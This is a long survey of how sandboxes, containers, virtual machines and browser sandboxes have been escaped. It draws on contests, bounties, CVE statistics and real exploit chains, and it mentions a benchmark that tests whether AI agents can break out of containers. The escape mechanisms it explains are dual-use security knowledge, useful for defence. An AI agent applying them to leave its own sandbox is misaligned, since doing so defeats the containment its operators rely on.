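# Track record of sandboxes, containers and virtual machines against determined attackers

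## What isolation is meant to do and how its record is measured

Isolation means running a program so that it can do its work without reading, changing or damaging anything outside the space its operator has given it. Operators rely on it when they run code they have no reason to trust. A web browser runs scripts from every page its user opens, a cloud company runs rival customers' software on one machine, and a developer lets an AI agent execute commands that nobody has reviewed. The limit that the contained code must not cross is called the isolation boundary. "Sandbox" is the general word for any setup that runs a program with reduced powers, including containers and virtual machines. Attackers have crossed every common type of boundary. It is harder to establish how often they do so and how much effort it takes, because the public evidence comes from people who have different reasons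 for looking for escapes and for withholding what they know.

### Kernels, system calls and trusted code

An operating system runs each program as a process, a running copy of the program with its own region of memory that other processes cannot normally read. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs with full privileges, so whoever controls it controls every file and process on the machine. An ordinary process cannot reach the disk or the network by itself, so it makes a system call, a request for the kernel to act on its behalf. The processor switches to kernel code, which checks whether the process has permission and, if so, performs the operation and returns the result. Linux offers several hundred system calls, many with intricate options, and a mistake in the code that handles any one of them may give the calling process control of the kernel.

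The attack surface of a boundary is all the code and hardware on the other side that the contained program can send input to. Trusted code is the code that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. A kernel driver for a device that the contained program cannot reach is trusted code, because it runs with full privileges, but it is not part of the attack surface. Sandbox designers try to reduce both the attack surface and the amount of trusted code, usually by placing something small and simple between the program and the kernel.

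The common boundaries form a ladder, on which each step down leaves the contained code sharing less of the host, the real machine underneath.

| Boundary | What the contained code has to itself | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Language runtime | Its own variables and a list of permitted functions | The process it runs in, that process's memory, and everything below |
| Browser process | A process with most of its permissions removed | The kernel, the graphics drivers and the browser's more privileged processes |
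| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel and a set of simulated devices | The hypervisor, the processor and the memory chips |
| Processor hardware | Protected memory regions and privilege levels | Caches, timing and the physical memory cells |

A language runtime is the software that executes programs in a given language, such as the JavaScript engine in a browser. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and isolates them from one another and from the host. The system inside a virtual machine is called the guest. Operators often layer these boundaries, so a script may run in a runtime inside a restricted process inside a virtual machine. Only a separate physical machine removes the shared processor, and that machine is usually still connected to a network.

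Stronger boundaries tend to reduce speed or compatibility, and operators weigh this when choosing one. Large cloud providers typically isolate AI workloads with microVMs (virtual machines with very few simulated devices) or with a substitute kernel that intercepts system calls, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Much of the open-source software for AI agents uses ordinary Docker containers.

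### Exploits, escapes and the attacker's starting point

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to gain access its author should not have. An escape is an attack in which contained code gains access outside its isolation boundary. Many escapes need an exploit chain, a series of exploits in which each gives the access the next one needs. Against a browser, one exploit might take over the process that draws the page, and another might break out of that process into the operating system. Some escapes need no software flaw, only a misconfiguration, which is a setting that grants contained code more access than its operator intended. A side channel leaks information through timing or shared hardware, bypassing the permitted interfaces.

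A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits or demonstrates before the vendor has released a fix. An n-day is a flaw that is already public or fixed but still present on unpatched machines. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching those machines. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies the catalogue entry for one publicly disclosed flaw. Several hundred organisations, mostly software makers and security firms, are authorised to issue these numbers.

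The threat model that fits all of these boundaries is an attacker who already runs code inside them. Browsers, cloud hosts and agent sandboxes all run untrusted code on purpose. Marchand and colleagues note that AI agents can execute code inside their container by design, so the open question is whether they can get out. In their experiments, the attacker has a command line inside a container, usually with full administrative rights there, and faces no monitoring and no need for stealth. They exclude attacks on hypervisors, hardware side channels and the persuasion of human operators. A wider account of isolation should include hypervisors and hardware, but persuasion is a different problem because an attacker who talks an operator into granting access has not broken the isolation.

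The reason the code inside is hostile makes little difference to the boundary, because the kernel receives system calls in every case. A criminal may have written the code, a malicious web page may have planted instructions in an agent's input, or the agent may be misaligned, pursuing goals its users did not intend.

### Contests and bounties

Pwn2Own, now in its 19th year, is the best documented hacking contest. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, is a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers. The rules for the May 2026 Berlin contest required entrants to bring a finished exploit for a named product. The product was fully patched and usually in its default configuration. Entrants had three ten-minute attempts within half an hour and could not control the exploit once it had started. Every flaw they used had to be new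 to both the maker and the organiser.

The rules also defined what counted as an escape. An attack on a virtual machine had to start in the guest and run code on the host or in the hypervisor. An attack on a container or microVM had to start inside it and run code on the host's operating system. The prize for taking over the Google Chrome process that draws web pages was $75,000, and the prize for doing that and escaping the browser's sandbox was $175,000. According to Trend Micro, winners hand over the exploit with a written explanation, and vendors then have 90 days to issue a fix before the organiser publishes the details.

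*Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), the organiser's notice to entrants, states that a random draw sets the order of attempts and that later winners against the same target earn less. The daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) sort entries into successes, failures, withdrawals and "collisions", in which the exploit works on stage but relies on a flaw that was already known. Collisions earn less money, but they should count almost fully as evidence about isolation, since the code still escaped a patched product.

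A failed attempt is only limited evidence that a target is secure. The ten-minute limit tests whether a prepared exploit runs reliably, and the results don't record the weeks or months of searching beforehand. On the last day in Berlin, Childs recorded that one team ran out of time against the hypervisor VMware ESXi and another team broke it. For hypervisors, the rules also exclude several optional components that an operator may have switched on, including 3D graphics acceleration. They count any known side-channel attack on the processor as an already known flaw, so contestants have little reason to bring one.

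A change in the number of successful escapes from one year to the next may reflect the contest's admission rules as much as the security of the products. *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (Security Point Break, 2026) reported that the Berlin event reached capacity for the first time, after close to 100 entries arrived in the final 72 hours of registration, and that the organiser turned away researchers who had working exploits. One of them gave a Firefox exploit to Mozilla instead, and Mozilla's fix disabled the exploits of other teams that had won a place. For the next contest, in Ireland in October, the organiser capped entries at 80 and admitted only researchers who had earned at least $15,000 from the programme, plus up to ten newcomers (Childs, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026).

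Bounties are standing offers to pay for flaws, with no public event or deadline, and the flaws people report depend on how much the bounty pays. Google (2024) set out the rates for kvmCTF, its bounty for KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel: $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine, $100,000 for the ability to write anywhere in the host's memory, and smaller sums down to $10,000 for limited reads. The Berlin contest offered $50,000 for an escape from KVM, or $100,000 if the attacker also ran code in a second guest. The two programmes test different set-ups, but a researcher with an exploit that worked in both would have had a financial reason to take it to Google. A contest without a KVM escape would therefore be poor evidence that KVM is strong.

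### Attacks in the wild

Attacks in the wild, as opposed to those in research or contests, are the most direct evidence of what determined attackers do, but they enter the statistics only when somebody notices them. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, the yearly review by Google's threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), covers only zero-days that have been detected and disclosed, and its totals change as investigators uncover older incidents. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited maliciously before a patch was public. This is narrower than Pwn2Own's definition, so the count excludes flaws that a contestant demonstrates and the maker then fixes.

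The review shows how hard such figures are to interpret. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the figure. They also worry that intrusions into routers and security appliances may go undetected, since most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal them.

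Stronger boundaries can increase the number of zero-days counted. If a new layer of defence forces an attacker to use three flaws instead of one, the same intrusion adds three to the total. Zero-days counted against mobile devices rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because several exploit chains contained three or more flaws and partly because researchers recovered more chains in full.

### CVE counts

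CVE counts are free to download and easy to misuse. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the official catalogue, contains 4,235 new entries for October 2025 and 17,004 for October 2026. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The increase came from more searching and reporting, not from software becoming four times weaker in a year. Epoch AI notes a large jump around April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds flaws on its own and had identified more than ten thousand serious ones by late May.

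The count of catalogued flaws depends as much on reporting habits as on discovery. By the end of April it was running 46% above a forecast made in February, and Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced almost all of the excess to two organisations that had scaled up their reporting. The forecast's researchers gave the trade site SecurityBrief a similar explanation, citing AI-assisted discovery and a 449% rise in security advisories on the code-hosting service GitHub. They revised their forecast to close to 70,000 for the year, but the actual count has since far exceeded that. These explanations are not reassuring about the software itself, because most of the newly catalogued flaws were already in it, unnoticed.

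The developers of the Linux kernel, the part of the host that containers share, took over the numbering of its flaws in February 2024. The kernel documentation's *CVEs* page says that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable and that this is often unclear when the bug is fixed, so the team assigns a CVE number to any bug fix it identifies. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, says that readers take this passage too literally and that the team numbers only flaws that might pose a security risk. The threshold is low on either reading. The documentation also warns that any one system uses only a small part of the kernel's code, so many CVEs will not apply to it. A count of kernel CVEs therefore does not directly measure how many flaws a process inside a container could reach.

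Few catalogued flaws are known to have been used in an attack. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news report on figures from Google's threat analysts, gives 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, roughly one for every 400 entries in Epoch AI's data for the same months. The two sources' totals also differ, with Google's analysts counting 10,740 disclosures for August 2026 and Epoch AI counting 12,252.

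### Academic attacks

Academic researchers publish attacks to prove that they are possible, and can choose favourable conditions, such as a particular processor model, a machine running no other programs, or enough repeated measurements to average out the noise. An attack that works in the laboratory may fail on a busy server with the latest updates. For attacks on hardware, though, there is little other evidence. Marchand and colleagues left side channels out of their tests because side-channel attacks need specialised equipment and particular timing, and Pwn2Own's scoring discourages such attacks.

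The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark Marchand and colleagues built to test AI agents, deliberately introduces known classes of weakness into containers. An agent that passes has shown that it can find and use such a weakness, but the result doesn't show whether a carefully maintained container has one.

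### What a missing escape means

A boundary that nobody has publicly crossed may be strong, but it may also be that few capable people have tried to cross it, or that somebody did so without being caught. Lack of interest was clear at Pwn2Own in 2025, when the organiser invited attacks on phones through the USB port and no one entered. VMware ESXi was not successfully exploited at the contest until 2025. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) described a flaw that let a KVM guest take over its host. The flaw had gone unnoticed in the Linux kernel for 16 years, so the absence of a public escape by that route during that time was no evidence of strength.

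The same doubt applies to some of the best current results. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) doesn't mention Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V or Amazon's microVM software Firecracker, either among the hacked products or among the targets of the eight failed attempts. The prizes for them were $250,000 and $100,000, respectively. Skilled teams may have spent months on both and found nothing, or they may have decided that prizes for other targets would be easier to win.

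Settling such questions would require a denominator, the number of serious attempts behind each success, which none of the five kinds of evidence includes. Pwn2Own comes closest because it announces failed attempts, but a team that searches for half a year and finds no flaw never enters the contest. Bounty programmes have no record of the hours that unsuccessful researchers put in, CVE entries cover only flaws that someone found, and attackers do not report their failures. A lack of reported escapes is stronger evidence of security when the reward is high, the offer has stood for years and skilled people are known to have tried, but it still cannot be turned into a probability. Ten public escapes from a hypervisor could have come from twenty serious attempts or two thousand, and the next attacker's odds would be very different in the two cases.

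## Sandboxes inside programming languages

A language-level sandbox runs untrusted code in the same process as its host program, so the two share memory and objects (bundles of data and functions). The kernel treats both as one program, so isolation depends entirely on rules within the language. The sandbox's author gives the untrusted code a list of permitted functions and tries to hide everything else. Developers like this approach because it is fast and lets a script work directly on the host program's data. Java and .NET have dropped it, the author of the leading attempt in Python disowned the idea, and the JavaScript library vm2 has needed dozens of security fixes in 2026 alone.

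### How a harmless object leads out

A script can escape a sandbox by following the references that objects hold to other objects. Suppose a sandbox gives a JavaScript script only a piece of text. The text has a reference to its constructor, the function that creates text objects. That function is itself an object, and its constructor turns source code into new functions. The script can therefore create functions that are not on the sandbox's permitted list, and on a server those functions can access the controls of the whole process. In *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, Borkent, who created the SCI interpreter for the language Clojure, describes this way out of SCI's sandbox and advises against relying on the sandbox wherever SCI runs on top of JavaScript.

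Blocking those two references closes only one route. Error messages, debugging tools and background tasks also hold references, and new versions of a language tend to add more. The sandbox's author has to find every current and future route, but an attacker needs only one. Even if the author found them all, the shared memory would still be exposed to Spectre, a family of side-channel attacks on the processor.

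### Java and .NET

The first release of Java included the Security Manager to make applets safe. Applets were small programs that a browser downloaded from web pages and ran on the user's machine. The Security Manager denied them access to files and the network, according to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal that began its removal. Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, so its developers could add a permission check to each sensitive operation. The library then grew quickly. In Java 1.2 the developers redesigned the scheme so that all code was untrusted by default and users granted specific permissions to specific code.

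The Security Manager decided on a request by checking the permissions of all the code in the chain of calls that led to it. Otherwise an untrusted script could have used a trusted library to open a file. But libraries often need rights that their callers lack. Even to look up the current time, Java's library must read its own time-zone file, so that part of the library had to assert its stronger permission explicitly. Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, counted over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. Developers had to review every change to these methods. Mullan adds that permissions could combine unexpectedly, so that a series of individually safe operations had an unsafe result.

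Oracle removed the browser plugin that ran applets in 2018. Java 17 marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021, and JDK 24 made it impossible to enable. Mullan and Buckley justify this by how much work the Security Manager took to maintain and how few people used it. Only a tiny number of applications ever enabled it, and most of those granted their code every permission. The Java case is therefore better evidence of how much work the design takes to maintain than of how often attackers beat it. Mullan and Buckley recommend sandboxing Java from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating system restrictions.

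Some Java developers objected to JEP 411. The campaign site *Discuss JEP 411* argued that most applications need only a fraction of what Java can do, and that the Security Manager let operators switch off the rest. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone also defended the principle of giving code no more rights than it needs. They have a point, since a container applies one set of permissions to a whole process and cannot give one library fewer rights than another. Restricting individual libraries helps much more when their code is merely buggy than when it is malicious.

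Microsoft's .NET platform had a comparable system, Code Access Security, which granted permissions to code based partly on where it came from. Mullan cites Microsoft's decision to stop supporting this approach as a sign that the industry was abandoning it.

### Python

Python once had two modules for restricting untrusted code, rexec and Bastion. Nick Coghlan (2013) called them "long dead" on the Python developers' mailing list. He recalled that Victor Stinner had proposed a sturdier replacement, and that he and others had told Stinner it wouldn't work.

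Stinner's replacement, pysandbox, came out in June 2010. A French chat channel used it in a bot that ran any Python code people typed, and hackers used the bot mainly to look for holes in the sandbox. The first escape came three months later and worked by changing the table of built-in functions that the sandbox relied on. Stinner blocked the operations used, but another way to make the same change turned up almost immediately.

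In 2013, entrants in a security contest found two flaws in pysandbox within a day. One leaked the contents of files through the error messages of a function unrelated to reading files. The other let attackers follow references from an error report back into the trusted code. Stinner fixed both, then declared the project "broken by design" after three years of work, in *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013). He argued that a secure product needs a codebase small enough to audit. Pysandbox depended on the whole core of Python, including more than 126,000 lines of C, and a single bug could be enough to escape. The protections had also made it nearly useless, because scripts could no longer do basic things like delete an entry from a lookup table. Several companies had already asked him about using it in production.

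He advised putting the entire Python process inside an external sandbox. PyPy, an alternative version of Python, offers such a design. The untrusted code runs in a separate process that can't read or write anything directly. It sends each request to a trusted process, which decides whether to carry it out. Even a script that gets around every rule of the language can only send requests to the trusted process. Others kept trying to restrict Python from within. When a developer invited people to break a new restricted mode in 2016, *Challenge* (Stinner, 2016) reported many flaws and a working exploit.

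### vm2

The vm2 library runs untrusted JavaScript within Node.js, the software that executes JavaScript on servers. It puts a proxy, a stand-in object, in front of each object outside the sandbox that this code can reach, and the proxy checks every request before passing it on. The sandbox fails as soon as the code gets one outside object without a proxy.

In April 2023 Singapore's cybersecurity agency warned of two escapes from vm2, each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 (CSA Singapore, *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library*, 2023). One worked against the release that had fixed the other. The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists seven escapes from 2022 and 2023. After the last, in July 2023, the maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced the end of the project. The project returned in late 2025, and by January 2026 the revived library also had a critical escape (heise online, *JavaScript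 Sandbox vm2*).

GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists about 45 flaws for 2026, four for 2023 and none for the two years between. The gap is little evidence of vm2's strength, because the project was shut down for most of that time. Not all of the 2026 flaws are full escapes. Some let a script crash the host or exceed its time limit, and others require the operator to have allowed a risky module. But many are failures of earlier fixes. One bypasses the fix for the flaw that ended the project in 2023, because the new check did not cover operators who had left a setting blank.

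Changes to JavaScript itself have also opened new holes in the sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes a full escape that works only on version 25 of Node.js, and GitLab lists others that appeared with version 26. Other flaws involve modules that vm2 presents to the script as read-only. The script cannot alter such a module but can still call its functions, which run with all the rights of the host process. In some cases, the script can use these functions to load an attacker's program into that process.

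vm2's maintainers no longer promise a secure boundary. In the documentation, they predict further escapes and strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. The alternatives they list include running each script in its own instance of the JavaScript engine, with separate memory for its objects, or using separate processes, containers or virtual machines. Yet Snyk, a security company, puts vm2's downloads in 2026 at about 1.48 million a week. Fixes have also continued, and OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence service, lists another critical flaw in late September.

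### Workflow tools

The same weakness also appears in products that companies use to connect AI models to their other systems. n8n, a popular platform of this kind, lets users add short JavaScript expressions and pieces of Python to automated workflows. The escapes below start from an account that can create or edit workflows, and most give the attacker control of the n8n server, which stores the passwords and access keys for connected services.

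n8n's original engine parses each expression into a tree and rejects or rewrites the dangerous parts before running it. Much of this depends on a list of forbidden properties (Pillar Security's *n8n sandbox escape*). In December 2025 n8n fixed an escape from this engine, and in March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited (SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*). The fix was incomplete, and BeyondMachines' *Critical sandbox escapes in n8n AI platform enable full server takeover* describes a bypass with the maximum severity score of 10.

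In *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, Nehorai (2026) bypassed both the JavaScript and the Python filters after n8n had strengthened them. The JavaScript escape relied on an old, rarely used language feature that the filter did not cover. The Python escape used extra information that Python has attached to certain errors since version 3.10. In both cases, the filter checked the code's form, but the code behaved differently when it ran than its form suggested.

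Two more escapes from the original expression engine followed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026) dates one to July, when that engine was still the default in the affected versions. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) dates the other to September. By then n8n had a new default engine, which the flaw did not affect, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083*.

Python escapes in n8n show how a second boundary can limit damage. In February 2026, n8n's users learned of two more. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* describes one that could compromise the entire host if Python ran on the main server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) covers the other and notes that running Python in an external runner limits the damage, although the default was to run it internally. Another escape in June reached only the runner's container (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026)), so an attacker would need a separate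 exploit to reach the host.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact code format that other languages can compile to, and it avoids the shared pool of objects altogether. A WebAssembly program, called a module, has its own block of memory and identifies each location by its distance from the start of that block. It can call only the host functions it receives, and it can jump only to checked locations in its code. A piece of text inside the module is just a row of numbers, with no reference to a constructor or to anything in the host. The module may still run in the host's process, but the boundary now depends on a compiler, which must turn the module into machine code that never reaches outside its block. (Chrome's V8 heap sandbox confines a JavaScript engine's memory in a similar way.)

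Compilers have bugs too. Wasmtime is a widely used program for running WebAssembly outside browsers. On 9 April 2026, its maintainers released fixes for 12 flaws, three times as many as in all of 2025. They had found 11 of them in a three-week search with AI tools, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). Two of the 12 were critical flaws that let code escape the sandbox, which doubled the project's total of critical flaws. One was in Winch, the newer of Wasmtime's two main compilers. The other was in Cranelift, the default compiler, and affected only ARM64 processors. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* notes that protections against Spectre, which are on by default, blocked the Cranelift escape.

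Researchers had mathematically verified the part of the Cranelift compiler that contained the bug. But a later version of Wasmtime had introduced the bug, and nobody had updated the verified model to match. After the maintainers updated it, the verification found the same bug as the AI search.

In April, the maintainers said that neither escape affected Cranelift on x86-64 processors, the combination most used in production and most closely scrutinized. Their AI search had also stopped finding new security flaws after its second week. In October they published two more escapes in Cranelift, both rated 9.9 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). One affected every type of processor, but only in older versions. The other affected ARM64 machines, including those with April's fixes, so the AI search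 had missed it. The risk is greatest for services that compile other people's modules, such as the cloud company Fastly, which runs customers' code on Wasmtime. The maintainers had reported no attacks using either flaw.

WebAssembly still has the better record. Wasmtime's few critical escapes came from compiler bugs that violated a rule engineers can state precisely and test, whereas vm2's developers have no complete list of the escape routes they need to close. The totals exaggerate the difference, because many of vm2's 45 flaws are minor and both counts depend on how hard people looked for flaws.

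A sound compiler doesn't help if the host gives a module too much power. Until version 2.0, n8n ran Python through Pyodide, a build of Python for WebAssembly. Rapid7's *Sandbox bypass in Pyodide-based Python Code Node allows arbitrary command execution* (2025) describes an escape that let a workflow's author run commands on the host. Trovato's *Technical Advisory* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.9. A WebAssembly module can start a program on the host only through a bug in the software that runs it or through a host function that starts the program for it.

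## Browser sandboxes

Browser makers assume that some web page will eventually take control of the JavaScript engine, so they run the engine in a process with almost no permissions. An attacker who takes over the engine then still controls very little of the machine. Well-funded attackers have repeatedly escaped that process, usually by exploiting additional flaws.

### How Chrome divides its work

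Google built Chrome as a group of processes with different rights. Renderer processes interpret web pages and run their scripts. The GPU process passes drawing commands to the graphics driver. The browser process has the user's ordinary rights, and it starts and supervises the others. *Sandbox*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Microsoft Edge, explains that the project's engineers treat a renderer as malicious from almost the moment it starts.

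On Windows, a renderer runs under an identity that has access to almost no files or other resources on the machine. It can't start programs, use the clipboard or send messages to other programs' windows, and Windows blocks its calls to the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics. When the renderer needs something it can't open, it sends a request to the browser process, which checks it against rules fixed before the renderer started. The browser process can carry out the request, change it or refuse it. Often it opens the resource and sends back a handle, which is a reference to that resource alone. For example, the rules in Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* send requests for the Windows fonts folder to the browser process. The renderer uses other messages for web features such as cookies, downloads and the camera.

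A compromised renderer can escape the sandbox mainly by sending a message that a more privileged process mishandles, or by attacking the kernel through the system calls it can still make. Chromium's engineers concede that they have no practical way to stop sandboxed code on Windows from making system calls, so a bug in Windows can defeat the sandbox. They also warn that some antivirus products insert code into other processes, including renderers, which may create security holes.

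Attackers can use Chrome's GPU process as an intermediate step in escaping the sandbox. Web pages can send it complicated graphics commands, and Chrome restricts it less than a renderer because it has to work with the graphics driver. In spring 2026, Google fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker who already controlled a renderer escape through Chrome's graphics code (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-7985*, 2026), and another that could have let an attacker who already controlled the GPU process escape (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-6314*, 2026). Firefox's developers had been counting flaws in their graphics code as full sandbox escapes. They planned to give Firefox a separate, sandboxed GPU process on every operating system during 2026, according to Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026).

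Site isolation limits what an attacker can gain without escaping the sandbox. Chrome once let pages from different sites share a renderer, so a malicious page that took over the process might have been able to read the victim's webmail. Since 2018, desktop Chrome has kept different sites in different renderers, and the browser process blocks one site's renderer from getting another site's cookies or saved data. Google introduced this partly because of Spectre, which can let a script read memory elsewhere in its own process. On phones with little memory, Chrome isolates fewer sites.

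### The V8 heap sandbox

V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, has been the most common way into a renderer. V8's developers reported in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in the wild from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of those flaws were in V8. Many V8 flaws are logic errors. V8 compiles frequently run JavaScript into machine code while the script is running, and its compiler may wrongly omit a safety check as unnecessary. The resulting code can then write past the end of an array. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language wouldn't solve this, because the compiler could still generate unsafe machine code.

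The developers expect such flaws to continue, so they added a boundary inside the renderer. V8 keeps its objects in a reserved region of one terabyte. To refer to other data in the region, an object stores a 40-bit distance from the region's start instead of a full address. Every 40-bit number falls within that terabyte, so an attacker who overwrites the distance can't use it to reach anything outside. For data elsewhere in the process, the object holds only a position in a table that the attacker can't alter. The scheme resembles WebAssembly's. The developers measured a slowdown of about 1% or less.

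According to the current V8 documentation, only harmful writes outside the heap sandbox's region count as violations. The developers assume that an attacker can change anything inside the region at any time and can also read memory outside it, for example through a side channel. The heap sandbox therefore doesn't protect secrets in the same process, and Chrome still needs site isolation for that.

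The V8 heap sandbox was not yet a finished security boundary when Google began paying for bypasses in March 2024. Its developers compared the version released then to a "beta", and a year later Google (2025) still described it as on its way to becoming a security boundary. *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, a talk at OffensiveCon, said that attackers would typically need one more flaw to complete a Chrome exploit chain, but left open how hard that flaw would be to find. The early signs were good, since nearly all the known violations were simple errors, such as missing length checks, that standard tools can catch, but few people had looked for violations. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) introduced a tool that corrupts the data trusted code reads from sandboxed memory, because such isolation mechanisms had received surprisingly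 little security testing despite their wide use.

### Safari

Safari divides its work among processes in a similar way. Its user-interface process draws the tabs and address bar and doesn't run scripts from web pages, according to 8kSec's *How Browser Exploits Work*. Scripts run in WebContent, Apple's name for the renderer, and a separate GPU process handles graphics. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes WebContent as tightly sandboxed. The GPU process has more privileges but still can't reach most of the phone. Safari and Chrome also share some code, including ANGLE, a Google library that translates web graphics commands for the device's graphics software.

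The main differences come from Apple's control of the whole device. Recent iPhone processors add a cryptographic signature to important pointers (stored memory addresses) and reject any pointer whose signature is wrong. An attacker who can corrupt memory must get around this pointer authentication to run code freely. iOS also refuses to run machine code that lacks an approved signature. Apple usually delivers Safari fixes as part of an iOS update, while Chrome updates separately from the operating system on most devices. People at high risk can turn on Lockdown Mode, which reduces the attack surface by disabling some web features.

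### From web page to kernel

DarkSword is a set of iPhone exploits that Google's analysts first saw in use in November 2025. It worked against Safari on iOS 18.4 to 18.7 and gave attackers full control of the kernel. It included exploits for six flaws but used only five on any one phone, because the JavaScript engine flaw it exploited depended on the iOS version.

| Stage | Class of flaw | What the attacker gained | What still stood in the way |
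|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine | Memory corruption | Ability to read and change WebContent's memory | Pointer authentication |
| Pointer authentication | Bypass in the software that loads program libraries | Code execution in WebContent | The WebContent sandbox |
| Leaving WebContent | Out-of-bounds memory access in ANGLE | Code execution in the GPU process | The GPU process's sandbox |
| Leaving the GPU process | Memory-management flaw in the kernel | Control of a media service with wider permissions | The kernel's own privileges |
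| Kernel | Race condition (an error of timing) in file-system code | Ability to read and change kernel memory | Protections against unsigned code |

The DarkSword attackers used one kernel flaw just to leave the GPU process, so the kernel was part of the attack surface well before the last stage. DarkSword's developers wrote every exploit and the final spyware in JavaScript. This made their work more complicated, but they never had to run unsigned machine code and so didn't need to defeat the protections against it.

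One fix can be enough to break a chain like this. Apple fixed both kernel flaws in iOS 18.7.2 and the ANGLE flaw in 18.7.3. On a phone running 18.7.2, the attackers could still have reached the GPU process, but they should have been unable to escape it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an older kit with 23 exploits, which formed five full chains for iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. Two of the exploits used flaws that Kaspersky had found in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign it uncovered in 2023. Google lists only two exploits specifically for escaping WebContent, both for iOS 16. Unless that list is incomplete, the attackers probably went straight from WebContent to the kernel on the other versions. By contrast, DarkSword's developers later needed two intermediate steps on iOS 18.

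### The escapes found in 2025

According to Charrier and colleagues, every browser escape discovered in 2025 was designed for a particular operating system or piece of hardware, whereas three escapes from 2021 and 2023 were generic to the browser sandbox.

CVE-2025-2783 affected Chrome on Windows. Windows reserves some values that look like handles but have a different meaning, and Chrome's message system didn't check for them properly. An attacker who controlled a renderer could use this to obtain handles the renderer shouldn't have had, and then inject code into a more privileged process.

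On Android, attackers could bypass Chrome's browser process. CVE-2025-48543 was a use-after-free (a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has released) in the Android Runtime, which runs apps' code. The bug appeared when the runtime rebuilt certain objects from a message. A compromised renderer could send such a message to a core Android service and run code there with system-level privileges. Charrier and colleagues had previously seen attackers escape from Chrome by the same route, using related flaws that were already public.

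Two other escapes used flaws in the graphics-chip software that phone makers install. CVE-2025-27038 was a use-after-free in Qualcomm's library for its Adreno chips. CVE-2025-6558 was an out-of-bounds write in the library for Mali chips, which a web page could trigger with graphics commands that Chrome hadn't checked properly. Attackers used each in a chain with one flaw in the renderer and another in the kernel or a kernel driver. CVE-2025-14174, the ANGLE flaw in DarkSword, also belongs to this group.

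These findings are evidence for Chrome's central design, because attackers who could escape on every platform with one flaw would have little reason to build separate exploits for Windows, Android and particular chips. But Chrome's own code also contributed. Its message system failed to check the Windows handles, ANGLE reported the wrong buffer size to Apple's graphics software, and Google fixed the Mali problem by adding a check to ANGLE. A browser has to pass some requests to the system beneath it, and each kind of request could let something dangerous through.

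### Attacks seen in 2026

DarkSword remained in use after Google reported its flaws to Apple in late 2025. A customer of the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense was using it in Malaysia in January 2026. A suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites from December 2025 until at least March 2026. Apple fixed the last of the six flaws, the bypass of pointer authentication, in iOS 26.3.

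The public record for Chrome is less complete. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a use-after-free that attackers were already exploiting when Google fixed it in November. According to *CVE-2026-125350* (Intruder, 2026), that flaw let an attacker run code inside the sandbox. A June flaw, reported in *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), also did so, as did a V8 flaw that Google fixed in September. An attacker who exploited any of these flaws would still be confined to the renderer.

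CVE-2026-5281, which Google fixed at the end of March, was a use-after-free in Dawn, Chrome's code for a newer web graphics interface. Penligent, citing the US vulnerability database, notes that an attacker had to control the renderer before exploiting the flaw. It therefore fits the later part of an exploit chain and follows the 2025 pattern of attacks through graphics code.

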